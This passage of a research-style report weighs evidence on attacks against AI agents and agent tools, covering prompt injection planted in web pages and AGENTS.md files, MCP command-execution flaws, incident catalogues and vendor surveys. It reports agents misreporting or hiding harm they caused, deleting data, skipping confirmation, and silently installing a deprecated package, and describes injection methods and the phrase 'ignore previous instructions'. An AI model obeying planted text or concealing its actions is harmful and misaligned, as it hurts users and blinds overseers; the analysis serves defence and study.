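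It is often unclear whether whoever wrote an instruction meant any harm. Sewani calls the people behind all ten of his pages attackers, but one page told the AI to write a poem about corn, and another labelled its instruction "AI funnies". The page that asked for a secret key also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking puzzle. Google's example of data theft was a website author's experiment. Sewani believes the PayPal request was a serious attempt because it gave the exact amount and steps, but a joke could include the same details.

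Sewani also takes similar wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a well-known joke would produce the same pattern. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases, and the most common one was a request for random numbers.

Other cases are harder to explain as jokes. The page selling the fake glasses contained 24 hidden attempts to get approval from an automated ad checker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One used fake software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers raised their pages' search rankings so that agents were more likely to find them.

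Ordinary businesses plant instructions too. In February Microsoft (2026) reported more than 50 promotional prompts from 31 companies, hidden behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking such a button gives the visitor's AI assistant a prompt meant to store a lasting instruction in its memory to favour the company in later answers. This is closer to covert advertising than to theft, but it could mislead someone who asks the assistant for neutral advice.

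Google, Unit 42 and Sewani identify no agent that obeyed the planted text they found. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed successful attack on an advertisement checker in actual use. Sewani writes that every case ends with "a real-world action" but names no agent that took one. Searching web pages finds planted text but does not show which agents read it or what they did next.

These searches also cover only some of the places where an attacker could leave instructions. The EchoLeak demonstration used an email, and a web archive doesn't contain private emails, company documents or private code repositories.

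### Wiz's blind prompt injection

Wiz came closer to observing a successful attack, on decoys running LangChain, Flowise, Open WebUI and Node-RED, which people use to build or run agents and other automated processes. According to Wiz, attackers sent text telling an agent to run a system command. The command triggered a callback, from which the attackers could learn that it had run and on which machine, even if the agent's reply revealed nothing. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection, after older "blind" attacks in which the attacker cannot see the result directly.

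The attackers then had the machine fetch more commands from Pastebin, a site for sharing text. This kept the harmful part out of the application's logs and let the attackers change it at any time. In successful sessions, they ended by installing a cryptocurrency miner on the decoy. The intent was almost certainly criminal, because a legitimate tester might use a callback but would have no reason to install a miner.

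The evidence that the attackers used prompt injection is weaker. Wiz did not capture their prompts, but reconstructed a likely one from the programs that had run on the decoys and from published injection techniques. Those programs show that the software carried out the attackers' commands, but not that a language model was involved. Node-RED, for example, has a built-in component that runs system commands, and Wiz notes that Flowise comes without a login. An intruder who used an ordinary feature or flaw might have left similar traces. A log of the text that reached the model and the tool call it returned would show whether the attackers used prompt injection.

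Even if Wiz is right, these attackers sent instructions directly to the agent through a server open to the internet, rather than hiding them in a web page or email that an employee had asked the agent to read. An exposed agent that runs strangers' commands is much like an exposed command line. The finding is good evidence that criminals attack such agents, but weak evidence that hiding instructions in documents works for them.

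### The file in the Downloads folder

Coding agents often look for a file of instructions in the folder where they start. OpenAI's Codex reads one called AGENTS.md, which developers normally use to describe how a project works. In October 2026, Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer.

Forever Security reports in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that it caught a file "on a real customer's machine" telling an AI agent to install function-color, a package from a known malicious campaign on npm. The company did not plant the file, and whoever wrote it was probably hostile. According to David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, Forever says it stopped the agent before any code ran and could not work out how the file got onto the machine.

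The widely quoted success rate of more than 90% comes from Forever's own tests of the attacker's file, as Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) explains. In most of those tests, the researchers replaced the malicious package with a harmless one that opened a calculator. They ran the real package once, on an isolated virtual machine.

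The attack works only if the user starts Codex in the Downloads folder and Codex already trusts that folder, which it does once the user has worked there. Forever says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads. If those customers are companies, a company may be counted even if only one employee does this.

Forever then wrote a file of its own for Claude Code. In about half of the tests, Claude changed a setting, which sent its traffic, including the user's login token, to the researchers' server. The researchers used a captured token to take over the account. This was a demonstration, and Forever does not report that the attacker tried it. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* mixes up the two files when it says that the one on the customer's machine contained instructions for the agent to steal session tokens.

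The idea that a website planted the attacker's file is also an assumption. This is possible because browsers can save a file to Downloads without asking, but the user may instead have downloaded it along with someone else's project.

On the scale of evidence used earlier, this case falls just short of execution on a real user's machine. A real agent seems to have started following a hostile file, but the firm's software intervened before any known harm occurred. The 90% figure is the chance that Codex obeys the file once it is in place and the user starts Codex there. It doesn't measure how many computers contain such a file, and Forever has described only one.

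### Why there are so few confirmed successes

The best-supported explanation for why real attackers rarely plant instructions is that they have easier methods. Most of the real malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected were meant to install ordinary malware, and fewer than 2% mainly targeted the agent itself. That gap is very large, even if scanners missed many attacks written as instructions. The people who published the malicious versions of LiteLLM used stolen credentials.

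Attackers may also doubt that prompt injection will make money. Google says that people used to consider it exotic and difficult, and that even compromised AI systems often failed to carry out malicious actions reliably. Whoever wrote the PayPal request gets the $5,000 only if an agent visits the page, has access to a funded account, can send money without asking its owner, and follows the instructions. A company that wants a recommendation only needs the AI to change a sentence in a summary, which may be why real businesses use prompt injection to promote themselves.

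Google found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published no counts, so the increase could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It expects attacks to become more worthwhile as agents grow more capable. The current rate of one page in 124,000 is still very low, and most of those pages contain no attempt to steal anything. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes the open web as slowly filling up with traps for agents, which may be where things are heading.

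Some of the attacks failed because newer models are better at resisting them. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised web pages containing planted instructions. Compliance reached 8% among smaller models that received the page as plain text, and was between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. Shaikh and Montaruli also found that successful attacks fell steeply between two versions of Claude Sonnet. Low rates are only partial protection, though, because an attack that 1% of agents obey still succeeds ten times if a thousand agents read the page.

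Models resist crude instructions much better than disguised ones. Forever found that a short request to install the package failed. The attacker's file instead hid the request in 13 kilobytes of dull engineering guidelines. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude Code stopped a blunt instruction that a library's own maintainer had planted, but that a demonstration that presented a harmful program as a routine security check worked unchanged on newer models.

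An experiment in August 2026 suggests that agents inside real companies follow plausible text too. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that researchers examined files that websites publish to help AI agents read their pages. On 120 of 6,214 domains, the files pointed to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. The researchers registered some of the names and published packages that sent back a report when installed. The first report from a Fortune 500 company arrived in less than an hour, and a few dozen more followed.

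Installing the package looked like part of the agent's job, so these files did not need to tell the agent to ignore its instructions. A search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would not find them. The searches may therefore have counted mostly the attempts that were least likely to succeed.

Attacks may also be succeeding without anyone recognising them. Unit 42 acknowledges that defenders have limited visibility into which techniques work. Even Wiz, which controlled its decoys and was watching for attacks, did not capture the prompts. Forever noticed its case because its software monitored the agent's actions, which most organisations may not record.

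Whether a successful attack would go unreported depends on what the attacker wanted. Someone whose assistant recommends the wrong spa has no reason to complain, and a company may never learn that its agent sent a document to a stranger. A person who loses $5,000 or all the files on a laptop will usually notice, although they may blame the agent for a mistake and never find the page that caused it. Planted instructions that request money also name the account that should receive it, so PayPal and the payment company Stripe, whose links appear in several of these instructions, could look for unexplained payments to those accounts.

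## Incident catalogues that separate harm from demonstration

Decoys, registry surveys and web searches each detect one kind of attack, so none can show how the kinds compare. In autumn 2026 two teams collected public reports of all kinds of agent failure, including accidents, and recorded which had caused real harm.

### How the Agent Incident Registry works

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source for their registry, including vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, academic papers, press reports and court records. They found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records. For each record, they retrieved a source and quoted a sentence from it. They set aside another 52 leads because they could not retrieve a source. The team did not investigate the events itself, so each quotation shows only that somebody made the claim. Thirty of the records rely on second-hand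 reports.

One person labeled the records, and a second checked all 487. The second could see the first one's labels, so the check would catch oversights but doesn't measure how often two people working separately would agree.

One label records how an event became public, and another records whether it caused realized harm, meaning a real party suffered a consequence. A working exploit against a live product doesn't count as realized harm unless it affected somebody.

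| How the event became public | Records | With realized harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or misuse in the wild | 110 | 92 | 84% |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 | 95% |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 1% |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 3% |
| All records | 487 | 184 | 38% |

It is not always clear which row an incident belongs in. In one of the two harmful disclosures, someone used an exposed release token in 2026 to publish an unauthorised version of a package. This sounds like the attack on Cline. If it is, the registry lists an attack on real users as responsible disclosure.

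### An average that depends on who publishes

The overall share of 38% is easy to misread as the chance that an agent incident does damage. It is an average of four very different shares, and the weight of each depends on how many reports of that kind people happened to publish. Suppose researchers disclosed another 199 flaws, and two of them again turned out to have caused harm:

(184 + 2) / (487 + 199) = 186 / 686 ≈ 27%

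The share would fall by 11 points even though attackers' behavior had not changed. If we instead leave out the disclosures and demonstrations, the share rises to 179 of 202, or 89%.

A few productive people could have an effect of this size. The registry's largest source is Embrace The Red, the website of the independent security researcher Johann Rehberger. The site's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts from August 2025, most of them about flaws in coding agents such as Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot. At that pace, the site would publish 203 posts in seven months.

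Kumar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on such sources. They used the 336 records in which a system built on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. Embrace The Red supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved harm, and excluding it raises the share to 31% (81 of 261). The ten largest sources, all websites, supplied just over half of the records, and excluding them raises the share to 40% (67 of 166).

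The mix of report types also affects comparisons within the registry. Realized harm appears in 8% of the records about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents, but 76 of the 83 assistant records came from disclosures and demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 records about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave both groups the same mix of report types, using the full catalogue, the shares were 42% and 45%. Some of the subgroups behind that adjustment contain only one or two records, so the adjusted shares don't establish whether autonomy makes a difference.

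Kumar and colleagues caution that year-to-year changes in the registry reflect the mix of disclosures and do not measure the risk of using agents. Using the data to measure trends is therefore risky, although the registry's website, Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026), recommends the data to researchers for that purpose.

The team also has a commercial interest in the subject. The chief executive of Enkrypt AI, which sells security for agents and MCP servers, co-wrote the registry paper. Anaconda (2026), a software company, announced on 4 August that it had bought Enkrypt AI. The announcement advertises more than 143,000 vulnerabilities across 73% of 25,000 scanned MCP servers, about ten times the share that Hasan and colleagues found in their smaller study. It mentions no attack that used any of these vulnerabilities.

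Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this conflict could affect what they collected and how they labelled it. They plan a correction process independent of their employer, but it was not running when they froze the data on 5 September. However, their main result is that nearly all the published flaws and demonstrations had no known victim, which does not obviously help sales.

### What ROGUE-AI counts

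The second catalogue comes from researchers at Texas A&M University. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes ROGUE-AI, a system that collects reports of agent incidents and recreates some of the incidents to test what caused the harm. This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed seven skill registries.

Their software found 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026, and traced each to the most detailed source it could open. It corrected 76 of the records, usually by changing a number, a date or a model's name. In two cases, the source contradicted the story. One was a headline that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

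To qualify for replication, an incident had to be confirmed and had to result from an action the agent chose. Wang and colleagues excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure, agents that did what a malicious owner wanted, and cases that they could reproduce only by training a model. This left 199 incidents:

| Evidence | Incidents | What is known about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in the wild | 72 | 62 had no attacker; 2 were prompt injection |
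| Demonstration on a shipped product | 89 | 88 involved an attacker; 76 were prompt injection |
| A vendor's own evaluation | 28 | Mostly the agent's own decisions |
| Threat report | 10 | Attack campaigns against agents |

Prompt injection accounts for 85% of the demonstrations but only 3% of the incidents that caused harm in the wild. Even if investigators had mistaken several successful injections for agent errors, the gap would still be very large.

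Most of the 72 harmful incidents were ordinary accidents. Data loss was the most common result, with 32 cases. In 23 incidents the agent acted on the wrong target, such as a live database instead of a test copy, and in 21 it took a drastic step that a human process would have required someone to confirm. Filters that look for planted instructions could not have prevented these accidents, because nobody had planted any.

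Two language models assigned the labels, and a third settled disagreements. When the third model relabelled the 72 incidents without access to the earlier answers, 66 of its labels for whether there was an attacker matched the earlier ones. The figure of 62 could therefore be off by a few.

### Why the catalogues disagree about attackers

Attackers were behind half of the harmful records in the registry but only about one in seven in ROGUE-AI.

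| Group of harmful records | Total | With an attacker | Without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry, all records | 184 | 92 (50%) | 87 (47%) |
| Registry, generative AI that acted | 81 | 44 (54%) | 34 (42%) |
| ROGUE-AI, harm in the wild | 72 | 10 (14%) | 62 (86%) |

(The registry's rows also include a few disclosures and demonstrations that caused harm. The first column of attackers counts its "in the wild" records, which cover misuse as well as attacks.)

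Some of the difference comes from the teams' inclusion rules. The registry includes cases in which the AI system was only a target (69 records, 29 of them with harm) and cases in which a person acted on what the system wrote. ROGUE-AI includes a case only if the agent's own choice led to the harm. The October attack on LiteLLM would probably not qualify, because ordinary code in the malicious update collected the victims' keys and no agent had to decide anything.

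However, the requirement that the agent acted cannot explain the whole gap. Applying a similar rule to the registry and restricting it to generative AI raises the share with an attacker from 50% to 54%. This is partly because the restriction to generative AI removes 43 harmful failures of autonomous physical machines, none of which had an attacker.

ROGUE-AI's exclusion of malicious owners may matter more. The registry counts a criminal who directs his own agent to break into a company as an attacker, but ROGUE-AI leaves such cases out. Wang and colleagues also put the ten campaigns from threat reports in a separate category. If all ten had caused harm, attackers would have caused 20 of 82 harmful incidents, or 24%.

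The share of incidents involving an attacker also depends on the period covered. In ROGUE-AI, it fell from 79% in 2025 to 43% in the first ten months of 2026, as incidents without an attacker rose from 13 to 77 and incidents with one rose from 50 to 59. People may have used agents for riskier work in 2026 or become more willing to report accidents, but these counts can't distinguish between the two explanations.

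The research organisation METR studies what AI agents can do and how they misbehave. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* contains 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Eighteen come from METR's own evaluations and 21 from documents that Anthropic published about its models. Limiting the catalogue to deliberate misbehaviour by agents is a narrower rule that can exclude nearly all attacks, such as one in which an agent obediently installs a malicious package for its user.

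*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 23 experts, argues that safety and security reports need different information. A safety report is about protecting others from the AI system, while a security report is about protecting the system from an attacker and needs more detail about who that attacker was. The paper also points out that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents when harm occurs, so a compromise without such harm does not have to be reported under that requirement. A catalogue built only from those reports would leave out nearly all the disclosures and demonstrations in the registry.

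### One record per campaign

The registry has one record for each campaign, however many packages the attackers published or victims they reached. The hundreds of malicious skills in ClawHavoc would therefore count once, the same as an agent that wiped one company's database. But a researcher who reports 20 separate flaws can account for 20 records.

The rule prevents an attacker who uploaded the same skill 500 times from dominating the registry, and it avoids relying on victim counts, which are often missing or unreliable. But it makes attacks look smaller next to accidents, because a poisoned update can reach hundreds of organisations while an agent's mistake usually damages only its own user's systems.

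Suppose one of the registry's 92 harmful attack records stood for 225 victims, the number that Microsoft estimated for the Nx malware, and every other harmful record stood for one. Counting victims instead of records would give:

(91 + 225) / (183 + 225) = 316 / 408 ≈ 77%

Attackers would then be behind 77% of the harm instead of 50%. This is only an illustration, because the other records do not all have exactly one victim, and a victim's loss can range from one revoked password to a whole business. Still, a single campaign whose victims were carefully counted could overturn the impression that accidents and attacks are about equally common.

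### The records that involve agent tools

Neither catalogue was designed to measure attacks on agent tools specifically. The registry labels records by attack surface, with separate labels for MCP servers and for skills and plugins, but its 38% figure covers all surfaces combined. The field for listing which tools an agent could access is marked "unknown" in all 487 records.

Of the 199 incidents in ROGUE-AI, 28 are in the tool ecosystem category, which covers MCP servers, skills and extensions. In 17 of these, the cause was an untrusted component, meaning a tool or package that was malicious or changed after the user approved it. In nine, the agent followed an untrusted instruction, a cause that covers prompt injection. Of the other two, one involved unchecked authority and one involved false statements by the agent.

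At most 12 of the 28 tool-ecosystem incidents caused harm in the wild. Of the 72 harmful incidents, 61 had one of four causes: a wrong target, unchecked authority, an agent that exceeded its task, or an agent that broke an explicit rule. Only one tool-ecosystem incident had any of these causes, so the harmful ones can include only that incident and up to 11 with other causes. At least 16 of the 28 were therefore demonstrations, evaluations or threat reports.

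Almost all recorded incidents involving tools are attacks, whereas most harmful incidents elsewhere are accidents. Tool incidents are also unusual in that malicious software causes more of them than planted text does, which fits what investigators found in the skill registries.

### Rebuilding the incidents with and without the cause

Suppose an agent is reported to have deleted a database because its tests were connected to the live system. Wang and colleagues check such a claim by building two copies of the situation on an isolated machine. In their first copy of the Replit incident, the agent has to fix a bug in a demonstration application, and the tests it would naturally run recreate a table in the live database, which wipes 1,206 records. The second copy, called the matched control, is identical except that the tests use a temporary database.

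The effect of the suspected cause is the difference between the two rates of harm:

effect = (harm rate with the hazard) − (harm rate without it)

Without the control, the researchers could not tell whether the hazard caused the harm or agents would have done damage on that task anyway. After each run, ordinary code checks the files, records or messages for harm, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. In 77 of 136 harmful runs, the final message from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm.

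Wang and colleagues built 108 replications of 96 incidents. They ran five models, usually three times with the hazard and three times without it. The models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. They also tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 63 of the replications. It caused harm in 12% of its runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63.

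The table shows the share of runs with the hazard that ended in harm.

| Type of replication | Number | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% | 28% | 22% | 7% | 9% |
| Untrusted component | 13 | 62% | 67% | 62% | 49% | 73% |
| All with an attacker | 60 | 13% | 37% | 32% | 16% | 26% |
| All without an attacker | 48 | 26% | 29% | 31% | 20% | 24% |

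Wang and colleagues emphasise that replications without an attacker caused more harm than prompt injection in all five models. This is correct, but the comparison leaves out malicious components. Attacks of all kinds together caused more harm than the replications without an attacker in three of the five models.

The high rates for malicious components are weak evidence that the models are easily deceived, because the user had asked the agent to install or use the component and the agent followed its setup steps. GPT-5.6-luna ran a malicious skill's installer in 28 of 30 repeated runs. In all 30 runs of another replication, it sent mail through a server that added a hidden recipient, the same method used in postmark-mcp. That server copies every message whichever model sends it, so this test measures the component more than the agent.

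A check outside the model can work better in such cases. One replication used an MCP tool whose description changed after the user had approved it. Harm followed in 15 of 16 runs when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when the software compared a fingerprint of the description at each call. The comparison would catch a changed description but not a tool that was malicious from the start.

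### What older models and missing details changed

Twelve replications rebuilt published exploits against real products, including EchoLeak and the GitHub leak, and harm occurred in only 2 of 180 runs. The models seemed to resist these famous prompt injections almost completely, but part of the reason is that the planted text often never reached them. It reached the model in 108 of the 166 runs for which the researchers had logs.

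Across all types of incident, the five models reproduced no harm in 51 of the 108 replications. Wang and colleagues then tried older and weaker models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, which reproduced the harm in 23 of those 51 without any change. One of the 23 was a $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer. They conclude that current models no longer make these mistakes, but this may be too strong, because 15 runs without harm are still compatible with a harm rate of up to about 20%.

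Another 16 succeeded after the researchers revised the replication. Three needed only more time for the agent to work. In eight, the researchers restored a product detail that the report had left out. For example, some applications automatically display images in an agent's reply, and loading the image sends private data to the attacker. A replication without that feature can fail even if the model obeys the planted text. Incomplete replications therefore partly explain the low rate of 2 in 180.

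When the team reran eight of the published injection exploits in these later rounds, five worked against GPT-4.1-mini, and between none and four worked against each of the five main models. EchoLeak and the GitHub leak still failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the older models, identified the planted requests as attacks and refused them. These results don't cast doubt on the original demonstrations, which used different models and the real products.

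The later rounds also explain the paper's headline figure that 89% of ROGUE-AI's replications succeeded. The main runs produced 57 successes out of 108 replications (53%), and tests with older models and revised replications added the other 39. A replication counted as a success if even one run was harmful. Wang and colleagues also applied a stricter statistical test to the main runs and found that the evidence clearly supported the suspected cause in 32 replications.

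Better incident reports would make such tests more reliable. Reports seldom include the model's version, its instructions or the conversation before the harmful step. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend recording all of the agent's messages, the tools it actually called, what they returned, and what it read from or wrote to its memory. They warn that these logs could expose private data, and that an attacker might design an attack that the logs would not record.

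The rebuilt incidents are more reliable as a group than individually. Wang and colleagues had another model rebuild 11 incidents without seeing the first versions. In the new versions that passed their tests, Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm in 11 of 30 runs, compared with 11 of 33 runs in the old ones. But the old and new versions gave the same result for only 6 of the 11 incidents on whether the model would repeat the harm.

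## Whether publicity overstates the threat or silence hides it

Both catalogues depend on what people chose to publish. Companies that sell security products have a reason to make attacks on agent tools sound common, and victims have reasons to keep quiet. The public record could therefore exaggerate some parts of the threat and miss others.

### Findings that lead to products

Much of the evidence about agent tools comes from companies that sell protection for them, and some quickly turn their findings into products. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, which announced a flaw in MCP in April 2026, also lists the protections the company has since added to its platform. The page offering the full report includes customer praise for the product and a button for booking a demonstration. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, cited its own survey of agent incidents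 when it announced the launch of an AI gateway.

Sometimes a larger company buys the researchers' employer. Anaconda, for example, bought Enkrypt AI a month before Kumar and colleagues froze the data for their registry. Pustozerova and colleagues include two people who demonstrated the GitHub leak while at Invariant Labs and now list their employer as Snyk, which sells a scanner for skills.

A commercial motive probably affects which flaws a company looks for and how it describes them more than whether its findings are true, since other people can test a published flaw. An OX researcher contributed The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), which links to a downloadable report and a webinar. Its headline is about 15,465 public MCP servers, but OX had 5,095 different host names after removing duplicates. OX warns that 15.6% of these are outside the United States, which is not a flaw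 in itself. The most serious finding is that six of the names were on expired domains, which anyone could buy for a few dollars to receive requests meant for the old server.

### OX Security's claim about MCP

A host starts a local MCP server by running a command from its settings, then exchanges messages with it through the server's standard input and output, a method called STDIO. OX found that Anthropic's development kits for MCP run whatever command they receive. If the command doesn't start an MCP server, the kit returns an error, but only after running it.

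This becomes dangerous when an application accepts the command from someone other than the machine's owner, for example through a web form for adding MCP servers. OX Security found many applications that did so, and ran its own commands on six live services with paying customers. One was Letta, a platform for building agents. Its web page let users add only remote servers, but OX found that the service behind the page also accepted local ones, so an ordinary user could run commands on Letta's production machines. Langflow had a similar weakness and gave a session token to any visitor, so an attacker didn't need an account.

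OX lists ten CVEs and marks three of them as patched, although one CVE number appears twice, probably by mistake. Its work is good evidence that many developers independently made the same error. It also goes further than a laboratory test because the flaw was in services people were using, but OX reports no customer who lost anything.

The figures in OX's headline are much weaker. OX announced that "up to 200,000" servers were open to takeover. According to *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, an apparent copy of a VentureBeat article, OX found 7,000 servers on public addresses with STDIO active and extrapolated the rest. OX does not explain in its announcement why the total is almost 29 times the number found. It is also unclear what OX counted. A server that uses only STDIO communicates with a program on its own machine, so an internet scan cannot detect it. OX may have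 counted web applications that can start such servers, but these are vulnerable only if an untrusted person can supply the command.

Counts of particular products are far smaller than the estimate of "up to 200,000". OX found 915 Langflow servers on the public internet, and Wiz later tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways. News reports made the estimate sound firmer. TechRadar's *This is not a traditional coding error* gave it as "200,000+ instances exposed".

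The other headline figure, 150 million downloads, covers the development kits in several programming languages. Like other download counts, it includes automated builds, some for applications that never accept commands from strangers. At the rate Anthropic reported later in 2026, the kits reach 150 million downloads in about 11 days.

OX also describes its attack on the code editor Windsurf as "zero-click", but in its own account the victim first visits the attacker's website and copies a prompt from it. The editor then changes its settings and runs the attacker's command without asking. OX says on one page that it verified such attacks in both Windsurf and Cursor, but on another that Windsurf was the only editor that needed no user interaction.

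### Anthropic's reply and the argument about blame

Anthropic told OX that it did not consider this a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change", according to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. Anthropic later updated its security policy to advise caution with STDIO and make developers responsible for securing their own code. TechTalks' *Anthropic’s MCP vulnerability* (2026) reports that Microsoft and the makers of LangChain also said the behaviour was expected.

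Anthropic's reply applies to an editor that asks the user before changing its settings. It doesn't apply to Windsurf, which didn't ask, or to Letta and Langflow, where the attacker submits the command to someone else's server and no user there can refuse it. In those cases, though, the mistake was in the application, which accepted commands from someone it shouldn't have. The development kit can't determine who wrote a command.

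The most detailed criticism of OX came from Hirschberg (2026), the technical chief of ARMO, which also sells security software. In *If “stdio” is a Vulnerability, So Is “git clone”*, he accepts that the research is real but calls its title "a marketing choice". He points out that many developer tools run commands from configuration files. Jupyter, which data scientists use to run code, has done so since about 2015. By his account, the editor VS Code can run a command from a project's container settings as soon as someone opens the folder, without approval. Most MCP hosts ask the user to approve each server, so he ranks MCP in the middle for safety.

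Hirschberg does think it is new that an agent can write the configuration file itself after reading a stranger's instructions. Developers built these tools assuming that a person would read the configuration before anything ran. He wants stronger approval for every such file and recommends monitoring which programs start other programs. ARMO sells that kind of monitoring product.

Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* calls his argument "technically substantive and practically irrelevant". It argues that a protocol's designer bears some responsibility when one default leads to more than a dozen CVEs in other people's products. That is a fair point, but it doesn't support the 200,000 figure.

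OX said a change by Anthropic would have protected everyone downstream at once. The proposals in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* include a list of permitted commands and a setting that developers must switch on before using commands that vary. Flowise already had such a list, and in its own tests OX got past it by using a permitted program to run a forbidden one. The setting is more promising because it would warn developers who hadn't realised they were passing a stranger's text to the operating system, but it would reach only applications whose developers installed the new kit.

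Less than two months after OX's announcement, CISA confirmed attacks on a feature of this kind, LiteLLM's connection test. Microsoft later investigated an intrusion that probably used the same flaw. These attacks support OX's warning that these features would attract criminals. They also support Anthropic's view of who has to fix such features, since LiteLLM did not check that the caller was an administrator.

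The Langflow case also supports OX. In January, OX told Langflow's developers that any visitor could get a session token. *MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) describes a security bulletin that IBM published in October about Langflow's automatic login, which was on by default and gave anonymous visitors full control. Earlier fixes had left that route open.

The confirmed attacks were on gateways that anyone on the internet could reach. These gateways are a small part of the systems that use MCP, so none of this shows that 200,000 servers were vulnerable.

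### Surveys of incidents

Surveys give the highest estimates of how many organisations have had trouble with agents. In the most quoted one, by Gravitee (2026), 88% of firms said they had "experienced or suspected" a security or privacy incident related to an AI agent in the past year. A firm that only suspected an agent had leaked a file could answer yes. Gravitee's examples include agents that acted on outdated information or deleted databases without permission, so the figure covers accidents as well as attacks.

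For Gravitee's report, the research firm Opinion Matters surveyed 750 technology executives in December 2025, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain, all at firms with at least 250 employees. Shadow AI Watch says the report also drew on a separate group of 919 people, so there is some doubt about which group supplied which results.

Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) drops the word "suspected" and says that more than 90% of healthcare organisations "have experienced" an incident. Gravitee also says that more than 1.5 million agents are at risk of "going rogue", meaning that nobody actively monitors or secures them. It bases this figure on 47% of 3 million agents, but that is 1.41 million.

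Other surveys produce very different figures, mainly because they ask different questions.

| Survey | What respondents reported | Share | Who paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee | An incident, experienced or suspected | 88% | Gravitee, which sells agent management |
| VentureBeat | A confirmed incident or a near-miss | 54% | VentureBeat, a news site |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an agent | 47% | Zenity, which sells agent security |
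| VentureBeat | A confirmed incident | 18% | VentureBeat |

The 47% comes from Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). The two VentureBeat rows are from the same survey, VentureBeat's *The agent security gap*. According to its headline, 54% of enterprises "have already had an AI agent incident", but two-thirds of those had only a near-miss, caught before it did harm. The 18% with a confirmed incident are about 19 of 107 respondents. Even if the sample were random, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 25%. The respondents also chose to take part, and people who have recently had an incident may be more willing to answer questions about one.

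VentureBeat also found that 42% of organisations that had an incident or a near-miss planned to buy or replace agent security tools within 90 days, compared with 14% of those that had neither. Vendors may therefore sell more if they persuade customers that incidents are normal.

Survey figures can spread into research and incident monitoring. Kodathala's *aiAuthZ* (2026), which presents his own security gateway, cites the 88% figure as part of its evidence that agent failures are "documented in production, not hypothetical". The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards includes an entry, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), about a survey in which 32% of organisations reported breaches of the interfaces that connect their software. The monitor's explanation acknowledges that the article describes no specific AI incident, so it would be a mistake to count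 such entries as attacks.

None of these surveys measures how many organisations attackers have reached through an MCP server, skill or gateway. They are better evidence that companies worry about their agents and have trouble controlling them.

### What only the vendors can see

Security companies can reasonably answer that hardly anyone else has the data. Koi's scanner detected the hidden recipient in postmark-mcp, and Forever Security's software found the malicious file on a customer's machine. Microsoft reconstructed three intrusions from its records of the commands that ran. A university team with no customers would probably have missed all of these. Readers who ignored everything from companies with something to sell would miss most of the known attacks as well as the exaggerations.

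Outsiders usually can't check the records, though. A company that labels a flaw as exploited without showing evidence, as Aviatrix did with mcp-remote, is asking them to trust it. Microsoft's detailed technical accounts of three intrusions are more credible than an unexplained total of attack sessions.

Vendors also publish results that do little to help sales. GreyNoise reported no MCP-specific attacks on its first MCP decoys. The flaws that Cyata found in Anthropic's Git server have no known victims either, but Cyata still warned that such dangerous combinations of tools "will multiply", TechRadar reports. Cyata may be right, but it sells security for agents and stands to gain if such risks grow.

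### Old servers that security tools overlook

A study from November 2026 shows how attacks could escape notice. Glow Labs, a security company's research team, examined transcripts of real sessions in which coding agents had installed or suggested deprecated MCP servers, which their makers had told people to stop using. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* gives the example of a developer who asked for a GitHub server. GitHub maintains one, but the agent installed an old example server from Anthropic that has been archived since May 2025.

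In 98% of these sessions, the agent apparently took the old name from the model's training data. In the other 2%, the user had asked for the old package. Glow looked only at sessions that involved a deprecated server, so the 98% does not measure how often agents choose one. In one session, the agent looked up the package, found a notice that it was deprecated, installed it anyway and did not tell the user.

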